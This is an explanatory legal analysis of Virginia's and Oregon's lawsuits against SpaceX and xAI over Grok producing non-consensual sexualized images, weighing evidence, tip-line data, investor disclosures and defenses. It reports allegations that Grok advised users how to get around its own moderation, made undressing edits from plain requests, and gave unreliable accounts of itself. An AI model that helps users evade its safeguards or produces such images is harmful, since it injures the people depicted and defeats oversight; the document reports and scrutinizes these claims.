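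Virginia and Oregon may have received assurances directly from xAI. Both signed the January letter to the company, which, according to the Maryland Attorney General, demanded that it ensure Grok was "no longer capable" of producing nonconsensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. Musk allegedly later made a similar promise. If xAI made that promise in a reply to the letter, the states would have it in writing.

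An assurance in a private letter is of limited use in a consumer case, though, because consumers can't be misled by something they never saw. It would be better evidence of what the companies believed about Grok, or wanted officials to believe, while they were making public statements.

### Which consumers do the states mean?

Virginia and Oregon have to show that the companies misled people about a service they used. The person an image harms most may not be one of those people. If a man uploads a photograph of a coworker who has never had an X account, and Grok generates an image of her undressed, she has suffered a serious wrong, but she did not rely on anything X said about safety. She could sue over the image itself, as more than a dozen people have done, according to Claims Journal's *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX* (2026).

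In *Attorneys General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against SpaceX*, the press release for his suit, Virginia Attorney General Jones says the suit seeks justice for "millions of Virginians" with X accounts whom the company falsely reassured that "their data and images would be safe". On this account, the typical misled consumer is a woman who shares a holiday photo because she believes X will stop strangers from altering it.

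The passage OPB quotes from Virginia's complaint describes a different harm, since it concerns safeguards to protect consumers "from exposure" to harmful sexualized imagery. Someone who never posts a picture could also be misled this way if they opened X believing it kept such material out, then found it in replies.

A woman who posted her photograph on 28 December 2025 could not have relied on X Safety's announcement of 14 January. For people in either group who were caught up in the wave itself, the states need the older statements, such as the zero tolerance policy and xAI's rules. The January announcement could have misled only those who posted, subscribed or stayed on X afterwards because they thought the problem was over. By then the abuse was much rarer in public, but the states have specific promises to compare it with.

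### Could Grok still make the images in November?

Both states allege that when they sued, Grok could still produce non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) and other sexualized images of people without their consent. They also allege, as quoted in The Record, that Grok "even advises users how to circumvent its own limited moderation measures".

Grok's current behavior matters because the states want injunctions, which are court orders about future conduct. If Grok had reliably stopped making such images in January, the states could still seek penalties for the companies' earlier statements, but a judge would have less reason to order the companies to change anything now.

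Virginia's investigators tested Grok shortly before the state filed, and Claims Journal reports that they found its image moderation inconsistent. This presumably means that Grok blocked some requests but fulfilled others that it should have treated the same way. The published accounts don't include how many requests the investigators made or how revealing the results were.

Where the investigators tried Grok also matters, because an image from the app would contradict a broad assurance of the kind the states attribute to Musk, but not X Safety's announcement about the @Grok account.

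The finding doesn't fit everything the states have said in public. Rayfield accused the companies of having "lied to our faces about non-existent safety measures", but inconsistent moderation still exists, as do the "limited" measures that Grok allegedly helps people get around. The complaints, as reported, make narrower claims than the press statements and mostly allege that the safeguards were inadequate. That is also easier to prove, since a single documented refusal would counter the claim that Grok had no safeguards.

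The allegation about advice calls for some caution, because Grok has given unreliable information about itself, as it allegedly did to Jane Doe, and may also have invented its advice on avoiding moderation. Investigators could test whether the advice worked, but it isn't clear from the coverage whether they did. Even bad advice would count against the companies to some extent, because a service designed to refuse a request shouldn't then help the user try again. If the advice did work, SpaceXSI would have a harder time attributing the images to people "working aggressively" to defeat its protections.

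### Where do the two legal theories differ?

Virginia is suing under the Virginia Consumer Protection Act. According to Popular AI, the state alleges that the companies misrepresented which safeguards they had and how well they enforced them, and that they intentionally concealed risks.

xAI did little to hide that Grok was permissive. It advertised a "spicy" setting, and Virginia itself notes that the companies promoted Grok's "rebellious streak". The alleged concealment must therefore concern something narrower, such as the risk that other users would use Grok to make sexualized images of real people without their consent. Someone could know that a chatbot tells dirty jokes without suspecting that it will make sexualized images of her that her colleagues can see.

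Oregon is suing under its Unlawful Trade Practices Act. Like Virginia, it alleges misleading assurances, and it also alleges that the companies failed to disclose known, significant defects when people received the product. Oregon has to show what the companies knew and when, and its evidence includes their own reports to a national tip line on child exploitation. The claim is probably strongest for people who first got the image editor in late December 2025, because by mid-January anyone who followed the news could have learned of the defect.

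Oregon's remaining claim concerns Grok's design. The state alleges that offering Grok without adequate safeguards was an "unconscionable" practice. In consumer law, that roughly means a practice so unfair that a business may not use it even if it tells no lies.

Suppose that in December 2025 X had put this notice beside the "Edit image" button: "Strangers can use this tool to sexualize your photographs, and we have not built reliable protections against it." The claims about misstatement and concealment would then be much weaker in both states, because X would have disclosed the risk. Oregon could still argue that X should not have offered the tool without reliable protections.

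Virginia also objects to Grok's design, alleging that the companies "stripped out industry-standard safeguards" and that Grok's system prompt "imposed minimal restrictions on sexual content". Virginia uses these allegations to help show that the safety claims were untrue and that the companies knew it, whereas in Oregon's case the same design decisions could themselves be violations.

Accounts of spicy mode differ slightly. Claims Journal and Stanciuc both report that, according to the states, the mode worked on existing photographs of people. Silverman reports that, according to Oregon's complaint, it turned AI-generated images into sexualized video clips. The difference could matter because an AI-generated image may not show a real person. But a photograph edited by Grok is also an AI-generated image, so a user could have made a video of a real person by editing a photograph and then animating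 the result.

### Which safeguards does Oregon call standard?

Silverman lists the protections that Oregon describes as industry standard and says Grok lacked:

- adequate red-teaming before release, in which testers deliberately try to make a product do what it shouldn't;
- adequate filtering of both the user's prompt and the finished output;
- independent evaluations by outside organizations;
- effective monitoring of the methods users find for getting past restrictions.

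Each safeguard would have had a different effect in December. A red team would very likely have tried asking the account to put a woman in a bikini, since users thought of it within days. Filters could have blocked many of the requests that followed, particularly the near-identical ones that people copied from each other. Monitoring would have helped later, as users moved to more extreme wording in public posts that the companies could read. An outside evaluator with no stake in the launch would have warned the companies, though an evaluation doesn't block requests.

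Virginia instead sets the standard by comparing Grok with other major developers' products. The Reuters test gives that comparison some support, but it doesn't show how those developers got their products to refuse, so it can't show that all four of Oregon's safeguards were normal in the industry. Oregon would need expert witnesses or other companies' documents to prove that.

Much of the argument may depend on what "adequate" means. SpaceXSI says it now screens every prompt and checks every output. If it had similar filters in December 2025, Oregon has to show that they were inadequate. If it added them later, that would strengthen both Oregon's account of the release and the company's account of its current safeguards.

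### What do the states want the courts to order?

Virginia wants an order stopping the alleged violations, restitution for consumers, the return of gains connected with the violations, and civil penalties. Oregon asks the court to find that the companies broke state law and seeks a permanent injunction, the return of gains, civil penalties, and attorney's fees. It has also demanded a jury trial.

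The wording of an injunction may matter more than the money. A court that found only misleading statements could order the companies to stop making them, and the companies might comply by promising less. Oregon's claim about unconscionable practices gives its court a clearer basis for ordering changes to Grok itself. Popular AI points out that the wording would also determine how freely the companies' engineers could choose a fix. An order that Grok must never produce a non-consensual sexualized image would be almost impossible to obey perfectly, but the companies could comply with an order to install a filter even if the filter worked poorly.

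Restitution returns money to consumers, and most people on X pay nothing, but subscribers do. This gives the January paywall some legal importance, because Virginia alleges that it didn't stop the abuse and "simply made that generation profitable". A court can identify the subscription fees, but the states would still have to work out how much came from people who subscribed for the image tools rather than for X's other paid features.

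#### How large could the penalties be?

Virginia can ask for up to $2,500 for each willful violation, and Popular AI gives Oregon's maximum as $25,000. The states must prove willfulness, which is one reason they emphasize what the companies knew.

If both courts found X Safety's 14 January announcement willfully misleading and imposed the maximum penalty, the total would depend on how they counted violations. If each court counted the announcement as one violation, the companies would owe $2,500 in Virginia and $25,000 in Oregon, a negligible amount for SpaceX. If each court instead counted one violation for every account holder the announcement misled, and there were a million of them in each state, the maximums would be $2.5 billion in Virginia and $25 billion in Oregon.

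The figure of one million is only an illustration. Jones says "millions" of Virginians have X accounts, but many of them won't have seen the announcement, and a court might refuse to count people at all.

Oregon asks its court to count each misrepresentation, omission and unconscionable tactic as a separate violation, rather than treating the companies' whole course of conduct as one. As reported, the request doesn't settle whether a misrepresentation in a single post counts once or once for each person who could read it.

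Oregon says its overall claim exceeds $1 million but doesn't give a total. Penalties alone would exceed that amount with 41 violations at the maximum rate. The same number of violations would cost the companies at most $102,500 in Virginia.

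## What did the companies know, and what did they tell investors?

Months before December 2025, the companies had reason to expect abuse of Grok's image tools. SpaceX warned investors about the risk in May 2026. The evidence made public so far is mostly circumstantial and consists of outside warnings, reports the companies had to file, securities disclosures and one former employee's complaint.

What the companies knew bears on the states' claims of concealment and on whether any violation was willful. Knowing that Grok could undress people is different from knowing that a particular safety statement was false. An engineer at xAI might have known what Grok could do while the person writing for X Safety believed the statement. A warning from August 2025 helps to show that the companies should have foreseen what happened when they opened the image editor in December, but it doesn't show whether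 X Safety believed on 14 January that its new block worked.

### Warnings before the wave

Ten days after xAI released Grok Imagine on 4 August 2025, fifteen consumer, privacy and child safety groups asked attorneys general, federal prosecutors and the Federal Trade Commission to investigate the tool's spicy mode. Their letter, the Consumer Federation of America's *Urgent request for investigation into xAI's "Grok Imagine"* (2025), cites a journalist at The Verge who got topless videos of Taylor Swift the first time she used the tool, without asking for nudity. It also quotes a now-deleted post by an xAI employee saying the mode "can do nudity".

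The groups found on 11 August that Grok Imagine did not offer the spicy option for real photographs that users uploaded. It still made nude videos from pictures it had generated, and those could look like specific people. The groups warned that xAI could lift the limit on real photographs at any moment and that doing so "would unleash a torrent of obviously nonconsensual deepfakes".

This limit may explain why accounts of spicy mode differ, since accounts that describe it working on existing photographs may concern a later version. The limit is also evidence of what xAI knew. The company most likely treated uploaded photographs differently because somebody there saw the danger in them, though it may have been releasing the tool in stages.

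The letter has two weaknesses as proof of what the companies knew. The groups sent it to officials, not to xAI, so the states would have to show that someone at the company read it or the news coverage behind it. It also focused on spicy mode, while much of the later abuse came from plain instructions to the @Grok account. Winters (2026) acknowledged this change on 5 January in *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok*. Writing for the same federation, Winters described the August product as a standalone app with some "friction for using real photos" and blamed "foreseeable and purposeful choices" by people at xAI. "Foreseeable" seems fair, because the August warning closely matched what happened. "Purposeful" is true of the decision to release the editor, but the letter contains no evidence that anyone intended the abuse.

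The requests on X may be better evidence of what the companies knew than the letter is. AI Forensics found that requests for the @Grok account to undress women grew after August. Users publicly addressed these requests to an account the companies ran, so employees could have seen the problem for about four months before X opened image editing to everyone.

### What does the former employee's complaint add?

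Devin Kim, an engineer at xAI from April 2024 to September 2025, sued the company and SpaceX in June 2026, alleging that xAI fired him for raising safety concerns. His complaint, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Devin Kim vs. X.AI Corp. and Space Exploration Technologies Corp* (2026), is mostly about racial and political bias in Grok and the risk that it could help someone build a weapon, with only a small part about images.

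Kim alleges that in December 2024, after xAI released Grok's image generation model, he complained that AI safety had too few resources and too little support. He says he told Jimmy Ba, an xAI co-founder who was his supervisor, and Dan Hendrycks, the company's safety adviser. If that is right, a senior figure at xAI heard this complaint a year before the wave. But Kim doesn't say that he warned them about sexual images or edits of real people. He also left three months before the editor opened to all users, so his claim that Grok made abusive images because it lacked controls is not based on what he saw inside the company.

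He also alleges that most of the safety team left after he did. The complaint gives no names, numbers or dates for these departures. The states could ask for staff records, which could show whether xAI still had anyone to test the image editor in December.

Kim's complaint alleges that Ba called AI safety "useless" and indicated that he would rather release an unsafe model than one that performed poorly. It also alleges that Musk expected proper safety testing and that Ba ignored that expectation. This account doesn't fit well with the idea that Musk himself wanted weak safeguards, though a court could still hold xAI responsible for a co-founder's decisions.

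### Were weak safeguards a way to win users?

Virginia argues that Grok's weak safeguards were deliberate. According to OPB, the state's complaint calls Grok a "lagging product" and alleges that the companies removed standard safeguards to push it to tens of millions of new users. "For these Defendants, weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature," Virginia writes. Oregon Attorney General Dan Rayfield made a similar claim in his department's press release.

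The 35 attorney general offices had used similar words in their January letter to xAI. Kelley Drye's *35 State AGs Don't Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern* summarizes the letter as saying that xAI had designed certain chatbot behavior as "a feature, not a bug", including by building models to produce explicit content. That claim is easier to support than the two states' current allegation that the missing protections were part of the plan, because xAI openly built and advertised spicy mode. A company could want to sell nude pictures of invented adults without wanting its users to undress real people, a distinction Musk made on 14 January. To prove the motive, the states need evidence that the companies saw the risk to real people and accepted it for the sake of growth.

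The business figures fit the first half of Virginia's argument. *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* reports that Grok's AI features had 117 million users a month, while OpenAI said ChatGPT had more than 900 million a week. SpaceX's AI unit, which includes X, had an operating loss of more than $6.3 billion in 2025. A company in that position has a strong reason to look for something its competitors don't offer.

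The evidence that the images made money is weaker. Revenue from Grok and X subscriptions rose by $365 million in 2025 and by $177 million in the first quarter of 2026, when X put the Grok account's image generation behind a paywall. That is nearly twice the average quarterly rise in 2025, but growth may already have been speeding up, and subscribers also pay for other features. Advertising sales fell by $100 million in the same quarter, which SpaceX blamed on an overhaul of its advertising tools. If the images drove some advertisers away, the weak safeguards may have cost the company money, although it could still have expected to profit from them.

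The limit xAI placed on real photographs in its app in August 2025 is also evidence against the states' version of events, because a company unconcerned with consent would have had little reason to impose it. But if xAI understood that its app needed such a limit, it is harder to explain why the @Grok account was editing strangers' photographs in December.

### What do the tip-line reports show?

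Oregon's most striking evidence of what the companies knew comes from their own reports to the CyberTipline. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US nonprofit, has run this tip line since 1998, and it takes reports of suspected child sexual exploitation from the public and online services, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. Federal law requires online services to report the cases they find.

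| Reports | Period | Who filed them | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 135,000 | 2025 | xAI | NCMEC data given to the Senate; xAI gives the same total |
| Fewer than 13,500 initially actionable | 2025 | xAI | Oregon's complaint, citing data provided to Congress |
| More than 127,000 | 1 January to 22 April 2026 | xAI | xAI's letter to the Senate |
| 116,850 | December 2025 | xAI and X Corp. together | Oregon's complaint |
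| 220,234 | January 2026 | xAI and X Corp. together | Oregon's complaint |

#### The reports that police could not use

The annual total is well supported. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026) gives it for 2025, from data that NCMEC supplied to Senator Chuck Grassley, the committee's chairman. NCMEC said more than 90% of the reports were originally inactionable because they contained too little information about the user. Ten percent of 135,000 is 13,500, so Oregon's smaller figure was probably calculated from that percentage, not counted separately.

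Oregon's word "initially" matters because xAI later resubmitted the reports with fuller information. NCMEC and xAI give different accounts of how this happened. NCMEC says it met xAI staff at the company's headquarters and then had to escalate the problem to X Corp., which intervened and led xAI to resubmit all its past reports. Fernández (2026), a government affairs executive, says in xAI's reply to the senator that the company "promptly arranged a live meeting" after NCMEC's feedback in late 2025, and had resubmitted reports for 28,255 users by 10 January. Fernández doesn't mention the escalation and repeats that xAI has "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation.

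In both accounts, xAI knew by late 2025 that NCMEC found the company's reports inadequate. NCMEC's version also involves X Corp., which was making public promises about child safety on X. That would make it hard for X Corp. to argue that it knew nothing about xAI's reporting problems.

Incomplete reports make it harder for the police to find a suspect, but they don't show that Grok's image filter let the suspect's request through. xAI also seems to have largely corrected this problem. In August 2026 NCMEC confirmed that the company's reports had improved and now included the prompts used to generate images, where relevant, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026). However, Michigan Public (2026) reports that two women who joined the Tennessee teenagers' class action in July allege the company did not adequately share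 information about a suspected perpetrator with the authorities.

#### How many reports concerned images Grok had made?

Nobody has published that number. A company might report a user who uploaded an existing abuse image, requested a new one without success, or received the image he requested. Across all companies, NCMEC counted just over 7,000 reports in 2025 of users generating or possessing AI-made CSAM, and more than 30,000 of users attempting to create it from an uploaded file and a text prompt. About 133,000 more reports involved generative AI in a way NCMEC could not determine. The committee's summary does not break these categories down by company.

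The reports also far outnumber the people reported. If the 28,255 users account for all the reports xAI had to resubmit, each user was reported between four and five times on average. Reports are filed on suspicion, so a large total is not a count of abuse images. Amazon's AI business filed about 1.1 million reports in 2025, then reviewed them and concluded that 99.6% were false alarms. Amazon's system was different from xAI's, so that rate can't be applied to Grok.

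For the same reason, the reports don't disprove Musk's statement of 14 January that he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images from Grok. *Former sexual abuse victims say Grok used their images, videos* (Johnson, 2026) contrasts a broader version of that statement, covering all CSAM, with a class action that accuses xAI of training Grok on real abuse images. That accusation is also unproved. The reports do show that his company had flagged suspected child exploitation more than 135,000 times by the time Musk posted. He may not have known that in January, but on 8 April Grassley (2026) wrote to him about xAI's reports.

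#### Why did reports nearly double in January?

Oregon alleges that the combined number of reports from xAI and X Corp. rose 88% between December 2025 and January 2026, and presents this as evidence of weak safeguards. The Senate committee's summaries give totals for xAI but no monthly counts for the two companies, so they cannot be used to check Oregon's figures.

The increase plausibly reflects more abuse, since it coincides with the wave of images. The companies may also have found a larger share of the material, since by early January journalists, governments and users were pointing out images of children, and X Safety had promised to act on them. If X had detected a quarter of such material in December and half in January, its reports would have doubled even if the amount of abuse had stayed the same. Both explanations could easily be true.

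A third possibility is that the resubmitted reports distorted the increase. xAI finished sending them by 10 January, and neither Oregon's complaint, as reported, nor xAI's letter makes clear whether the monthly totals include them. If NCMEC counted just one new January report for each of the 28,255 users, those reports would account for more than a quarter of the increase. If xAI sent most of the resubmitted reports in December, they would instead have made the rise look smaller than it was.

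Much of the January total must also have come from the social network. xAI says it filed about 127,000 reports between New Year and 22 April. Even if it filed all of them in January, X Corp. would have filed the other 93,000. X Corp.'s reports can concern anything its users post or send, including old abuse images that have nothing to do with Grok.

Reporting habits can change sharply for other reasons. In April 2025, Senator Blackburn's office (2025) announced letters asking X and three other companies why their reports had fallen since Congress passed the REPORT Act, which widened what companies must report. But reports of child sex trafficking from all sources rose from 5,976 in the first half of 2024 to 62,891 in the first half of 2025, an increase that NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a wake up call* attributes to the same law. NCMEC's *Data Insights* cautions that the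 organization's figures represent "only a level of reporting" and do not measure how common a crime is or how many children have been abused.

Oregon could make the comparison much more informative by separating xAI's reports from X's, removing resubmissions, and counting only Grok-generated images, grouped by the date they were generated. The companies should have the records to do this. Some of the reports were useful. Techdirt notes that police have arrested several people for using Grok to produce CSAM, in some cases because of X's reports to NCMEC.

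### What did SpaceX tell investors?

In its IPO filing on 20 May 2026, SpaceX told investors that Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes, which have fewer filters, carried "heightened risks", including "potential nonconsensual or exploitative imagery". It also disclosed investigations in the United States and other countries over allegations that people had used Grok to create sexualized images of apparent minors, as well as several class actions. SpaceX added that it could lose access to some markets because of misuse of its AI products, and acknowledged that this had already happened.

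The filing is much franker than what X told consumers in January. X Safety posted then that X had zero tolerance for non-consensual nudity and had taken technical measures against certain edits. Four months later, investors could read in the filing that SpaceX was selling modes that might produce such images.

The contrast doesn't prove that the January statements were false. US securities law requires companies to describe significant risks before they sell shares, and lawyers tend to include anything that might later cause a loss. Listing a risk doesn't amount to admitting that it has happened. SpaceX described what these modes could do but did not concede that its safeguards had failed. A promise to remove prohibited images is also compatible with a warning that some may appear.

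But SpaceX's warning was more specific than a general risk disclosure. SpaceX named two modes, said they were riskier than its standard products, and explained that it had designed them to be less reserved. It therefore can't easily claim that, after 20 May, it didn't know about the risk of non-consensual images from spicy mode. The filing is weaker evidence of what SpaceX knew in January, since the company may have learned about the risk from the wave itself. It also contains little about bikini edits by the @Grok account.

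The date matters most for Musk's alleged assurance that Grok could no longer generate such images. If he gave it after May, he was ruling out something his own company had told investors might happen. If he gave it in January, the states would need evidence from that month.

#### The $530 million

SpaceX also reported that, as of December 2025, it had set aside $530 million for possible losses from litigation. Wired's subheading says the company did so "in part" because of complaints about Grok's sexualized images, but the article says only that some of the losses "could stem from" them. SpaceX has other legal disputes, and how much of the money relates to Grok isn't public.

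Under US accounting rules, a company generally records such a sum when it considers a loss probable and can estimate the amount. A company that expects to settle can do this without accepting that it did anything wrong. The timing also makes the money harder to tie to the images, because the wave of images had barely begun at the end of December, and Ashley St. Clair and Jane Doe did not sue until January. Accountants can consider later events when they prepare year-end figures, but only the breakdown behind the $530 million would show whether they did so here.

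#### The October disclosure

In October 2026, SpaceX told investors in another securities filing that Virginia was considering legal action, Stanciuc reports. The company therefore knew at least three weeks before the suit that the state had serious objections. The disclosure doesn't show that SpaceX agreed with them, because it would have had to consider disclosing a threatened lawsuit even if it had thought the claims were baseless.

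The disclosure could still matter to the argument about willfulness. If Virginia's investigators ran their tests after the disclosure, and Grok's moderation was as inconsistent as they say, then SpaceX left the problem in place knowing that Virginia might sue.

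## How do the companies answer, and how strong are the legal arguments?

The companies blame users who deliberately broke the rules, and say Grok now screens both users' requests and its own output. This does little to answer the claim that they misdescribed their safeguards, because those descriptions could be inaccurate even if users broke the rules. Their legal defenses are more promising. Section 230, the US law that shields platforms from liability for what users post, may protect X where it failed to remove pictures, though probably not where Grok made them. In a free-speech case, xAI has already persuaded a federal appeals court to put a Minnesota law against nudification on hold.

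### The statement of 23 November

X Safety posted the companies' answer on the day the states sued, and Rankin attributes the same words to SpaceXSI. In the passages Harrison Dupré quotes, X Safety said that people who tried to use Grok Imagine to make sexual content involving minors or nonconsensual explicit images of real people deliberately broke the terms of service and were "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". That may be fair for much of this content, but it doesn't address the bikini edits by the @Grok account, which made up a large part of the wave and needed only a plain request.

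The companies' logs would show how many users tried to get around a safeguard, but until those become public, the best evidence on adult images is xAI's published instructions to Grok. Berger Montague's complaint for Jane Doe quotes a system prompt for Grok 4.1 that included the instruction that, unless told otherwise, "you have no restrictions on adult sexual content or offensive content". Another published prompt barred Grok from creating child sexual abuse material, including fictional depictions. These prompts make it harder to argue that users had to work aggressively to get sexual images of adults, though they don't reveal what filters the image model had.

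Whether users "deliberately" violated the terms also depends on whether they knew them. PPC Land's *xAI loses Texas venue bid* reports that on 13 August a federal judge in San Jose ruled in a privacy case that Grok's sign-up page and chat screen had not given a user conspicuous enough notice of the terms to form a contract. Users don't need to read the terms to know that sexualizing a child is wrong, but someone who requested a bikini edit in December 2025 may not have been knowingly breaking xAI's rules, which were unclear about such edits at the time.

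SpaceXSI also said it "acted promptly" to tighten protections after bad actors misused Grok Imagine "earlier this year". X restricted the @Grok account to subscribers 11 days after the account posted the picture of two girls on 28 December, and announced the block on revealing edits six days later. Berger Montague's complaint cites researchers' estimate that Grok was still generating 1,500 sexualized deepfakes an hour on 9 January, after the restriction to subscribers. Seventeen days might be quick for building and testing a new filter, but X could have switched off image editing for everyone while it worked on the filter, as it had for free users.

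#### Screening every request and every output

SpaceXSI says classifiers screen every request before Grok generates anything and every output afterward. That could be true even if harmful images regularly got through, because a tester who obtains a prohibited image shows that both checks missed it, not that either was absent.

Suppose each check catches 99% of what it should. A million abusive requests would then produce about 100 images if the two checks made unrelated mistakes, but 10,000 if both missed the same requests. Some overlap is likely, because a harmlessly worded request for swimwear can produce a picture that looks like an ordinary beach photo, which both checks could miss. An error rate for each kind of request would be much better evidence of safety than the word "every".

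The claim also describes November 2026. Jane Doe alleges that xAI had not properly implemented prompt filtering in the version of Grok on X when the wave began, and makes a similar allegation about image classifiers. Her lawyers overstate their case by saying that proper filtering would have prevented all the deepfakes, since no filter catches everything. But xAI's records should show when it installed each classifier, and the states can demand those records.

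#### "Designed to refuse"

In the same statement, SpaceXSI described its protections as "designed to refuse" any request for explicit images of minors or real people. Protections designed to refuse these requests can still fail to do so. Internal documents could show whether the company designed them to refuse, but only testing can show whether they do.

A missing image isn't proof of a refusal either. NPR reporters tried the prompt "put her in a bikini" on several chatbots in July, according to Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026). Google's and OpenAI's chatbots refused. A free version of Grok showed an error loading images, which a safeguard may or may not have caused.

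#### Penalties and the police

Last, the company claims that it penalizes accounts and notifies the police when users try to break its safeguards. Public evidence supports part of this. MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports that xAI has begun suing users it accuses of evading Grok's blocks, and xAI's many tip-line reports show that it alerts the authorities at least some of the time.

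In one lawsuit, a Wyoming woman in her twenties, called Jane Doe 4, alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make about 7,000 sexually explicit images and videos from one photograph of her at about age 11. She alleges that xAI sent a single tip about her, in February, without any of the images, and didn't give investigators his IP address even after several requests. If she is right, "notifying law enforcement" was literally true in this case but implied far more help than xAI gave. The number of images also casts doubt on how effectively outputs were screened, although he may have made many of them before the current classifiers existed.

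SpaceXSI called attempting to create this material "a serious crime". That is true of sexual images of children, but privately requesting such images of adults may be legal, depending on where the user lives.

### Is "zero tolerance" a fact or an aspiration?

Consumer law generally does not prohibit puffery, which is praise too vague for a sensible buyer to rely on, such as "the best coffee in town". The companies could argue that "zero tolerance" is puffery. They could say that the phrase expressed how seriously X takes abuse, and that everyone understands a network with hundreds of millions of users will contain some prohibited posts.

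This argument works fairly well for the phrase alone but less well for the statements around it. X Safety was describing what the companies do when it said that X removes certain content and that technical measures prevent certain edits. Virginia's consumer protection statute prohibits a "false promise" as well as a misrepresentation, so the state could also challenge a promise about the future if it could show that the companies never intended to keep it.

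The City of Baltimore argues that the companies' rules were deceptive because the companies were "violating them through Grok". Most platforms that promise zero tolerance mean they will act against other people, and can explain a failure by saying they didn't catch an offender in time. Here, the companies' own account posted the images. Even if "zero tolerance" is aspirational, a reader could reasonably take it to mean at least that X's own chatbot would not publish the material. The argument helps Virginia and Oregon most with images of children, which the policy covers most clearly.

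### Can an accurate sentence mislead?

An accurate statement can mislead if it leaves out something readers need to know. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer protection law, has applied this principle since 1983 by asking whether a statement or omission is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably. Oregon's statute explicitly treats a failure to disclose a fact as a kind of representation.

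X Safety's announcement of 14 January said technological measures would stop the Grok account from making certain edits. The companies can reply that the wording specified that account, and that reporters easily noticed the limit, since the Associated Press pointed out the next morning that other tools were still available. A consumer protection law that punished companies for whatever careless readers assumed would discourage them from announcing partial fixes.

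The states' answer is strongest for the tools on X itself. A woman deciding in late January whether to post a holiday photo there might have read that the Grok account would no longer undress people. She probably wouldn't know or care that a stranger could alter her photo either by tagging the account or by pressing "Edit image" beside it. If the "Edit image" button could still undress people, X Safety's statement left her with the false impression that her photo was safe from this.

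It's harder to say that X Safety's announcement misled a reader about Grok's separate app and website, which Virginia emphasizes. X Safety speaks for X, and a reader might not expect it to describe products elsewhere. But sister companies ran X and Grok, and the public was asking whether *Grok* had stopped making sexualized images, so a court could still decide that the announcement should have addressed the app and website.

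### Does users' misconduct excuse a claim about safeguards?

A statement about a safeguard describes what happens when someone tries to misuse a product, so pointing out that someone misused it doesn't show that the statement was true. If a lockmaker advertises a lock that nobody can pick and burglars open it with a paper clip, the advertisement is false, even though the burglars are to blame for the burglaries.

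The companies' defense depends heavily on how users got the images. Few consumers expect a safeguard to stop every expert who spends hours attacking it. The companies could fairly say that their measures worked as a reasonable person would expect if Virginia's investigators obtained images only through elaborate jailbreaks, but not if plain requests were enough. The investigators' prompts could therefore be some of the most important evidence in the case.

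User misconduct is a better answer to Oregon's claim that offering Grok was unconscionable, because that claim requires the court to consider whether the safeguards were adequate against foreseeable misuse. But the companies foresaw some of this misuse. *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) quotes SpaceX's IPO filing, in which the company told investors that third parties had already used its AI for improper purposes and that it might lack "insight into, or control over" what they did.

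### Does Section 230 cover images that Grok makes?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. If a user defames someone in a post on X, that person can generally sue the user but not X. The protection doesn't apply to content the service itself created. Under the statute, anyone "responsible, in whole or in part" for creating or developing information is a provider of it, so a piece of content can have more than one provider.

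The companies' best argument is that the user supplies both the photograph and the idea. In its brief, Minnesota quotes xAI describing Grok Imagine's output as "images and videos that users create", which would make Grok a tool like a photo editor. Baltimore argues in its complaint that Grok itself "functions as the creator of these images".

Baltimore's description is closer to what happens. When a user types "put her in a bikini," the model produces everything in the picture that makes it harmful, whereas someone using a photo editor has to draw or paste the body. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a website loses its Section 230 protection for unlawful content that it helps to develop. It is hard to see how generating the unlawful part of an image would not count as helping to develop it, although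 how the law's old wording applies to AI remains unsettled.

#### Removal, and promises about it

X has a much better claim to protection when a user posts a picture they made elsewhere and X is slow to remove it. The states would say they are suing over X's promises, not the post. That argument has had mixed results.

A California federal judge recently dismissed a proposed class action alleging that Google falsely advertised its app store as safe when it carried scam apps. According to Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*, the judge found that Section 230 barred the claims, though the plaintiffs may revise them. If courts in Virginia and Oregon took the same view, a general assurance that X is safe might not support a claim about other people's posts.

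Two earlier decisions by the Ninth Circuit, which covers Oregon, help the states. In *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009), a woman said Yahoo had broken its promise to remove fake profiles in which her former boyfriend had posted nude pictures of her. The court held that Section 230 barred her negligence claim but not her claim based on the promise. It also warned that a general monitoring policy would not be enough to support a claim based on a promise. In *Estate of Bride v. Yolo Technologies* (2024), the company behind an anonymous messaging app had told users it had "no tolerance" for abusive users and would ban them. The court let misrepresentation claims proceed but dismissed claims that the app's design was defective.

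X's wording was almost identical to the phrase "no tolerance" in *Yolo*. But the court there was deciding whether Section 230 blocked the claim, not whether the phrase was puffery. The plaintiffs also had a specific promise to ban and unmask harassers. X's closest equivalents are its statements that it removes illegal content and suspends accounts. State courts also don't have to follow federal appeals courts' reading of a federal statute, though they usually take it seriously.

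Section 230 could also limit what a court orders. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, held that Section 230 overrides a Texas requirement for platforms to monitor and filter content. X could raise the same objection to an order to filter its users' posts. The objection would be weaker against an order that Grok refuse certain requests, because that order would concern the companies' own product.

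X has invoked Section 230 before, in a lawsuit over a Minnesota law that criminalizes sharing some deepfakes near elections. A federal judge rejected that claim, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*, but left X's free-speech claim undecided.

### Do free-speech protections apply?

First Amendment arguments offer the companies little help with the safety statements, because the amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech under the US Supreme Court's *Central Hudson* decision (1980). The companies could argue that X Safety's post contributed to a public controversy and was not an advertisement. Nike made that argument about its answers to criticism of working conditions in its suppliers' factories. California's supreme court rejected it in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), and the US Supreme Court later dismissed Nike's appeal without deciding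 the question.

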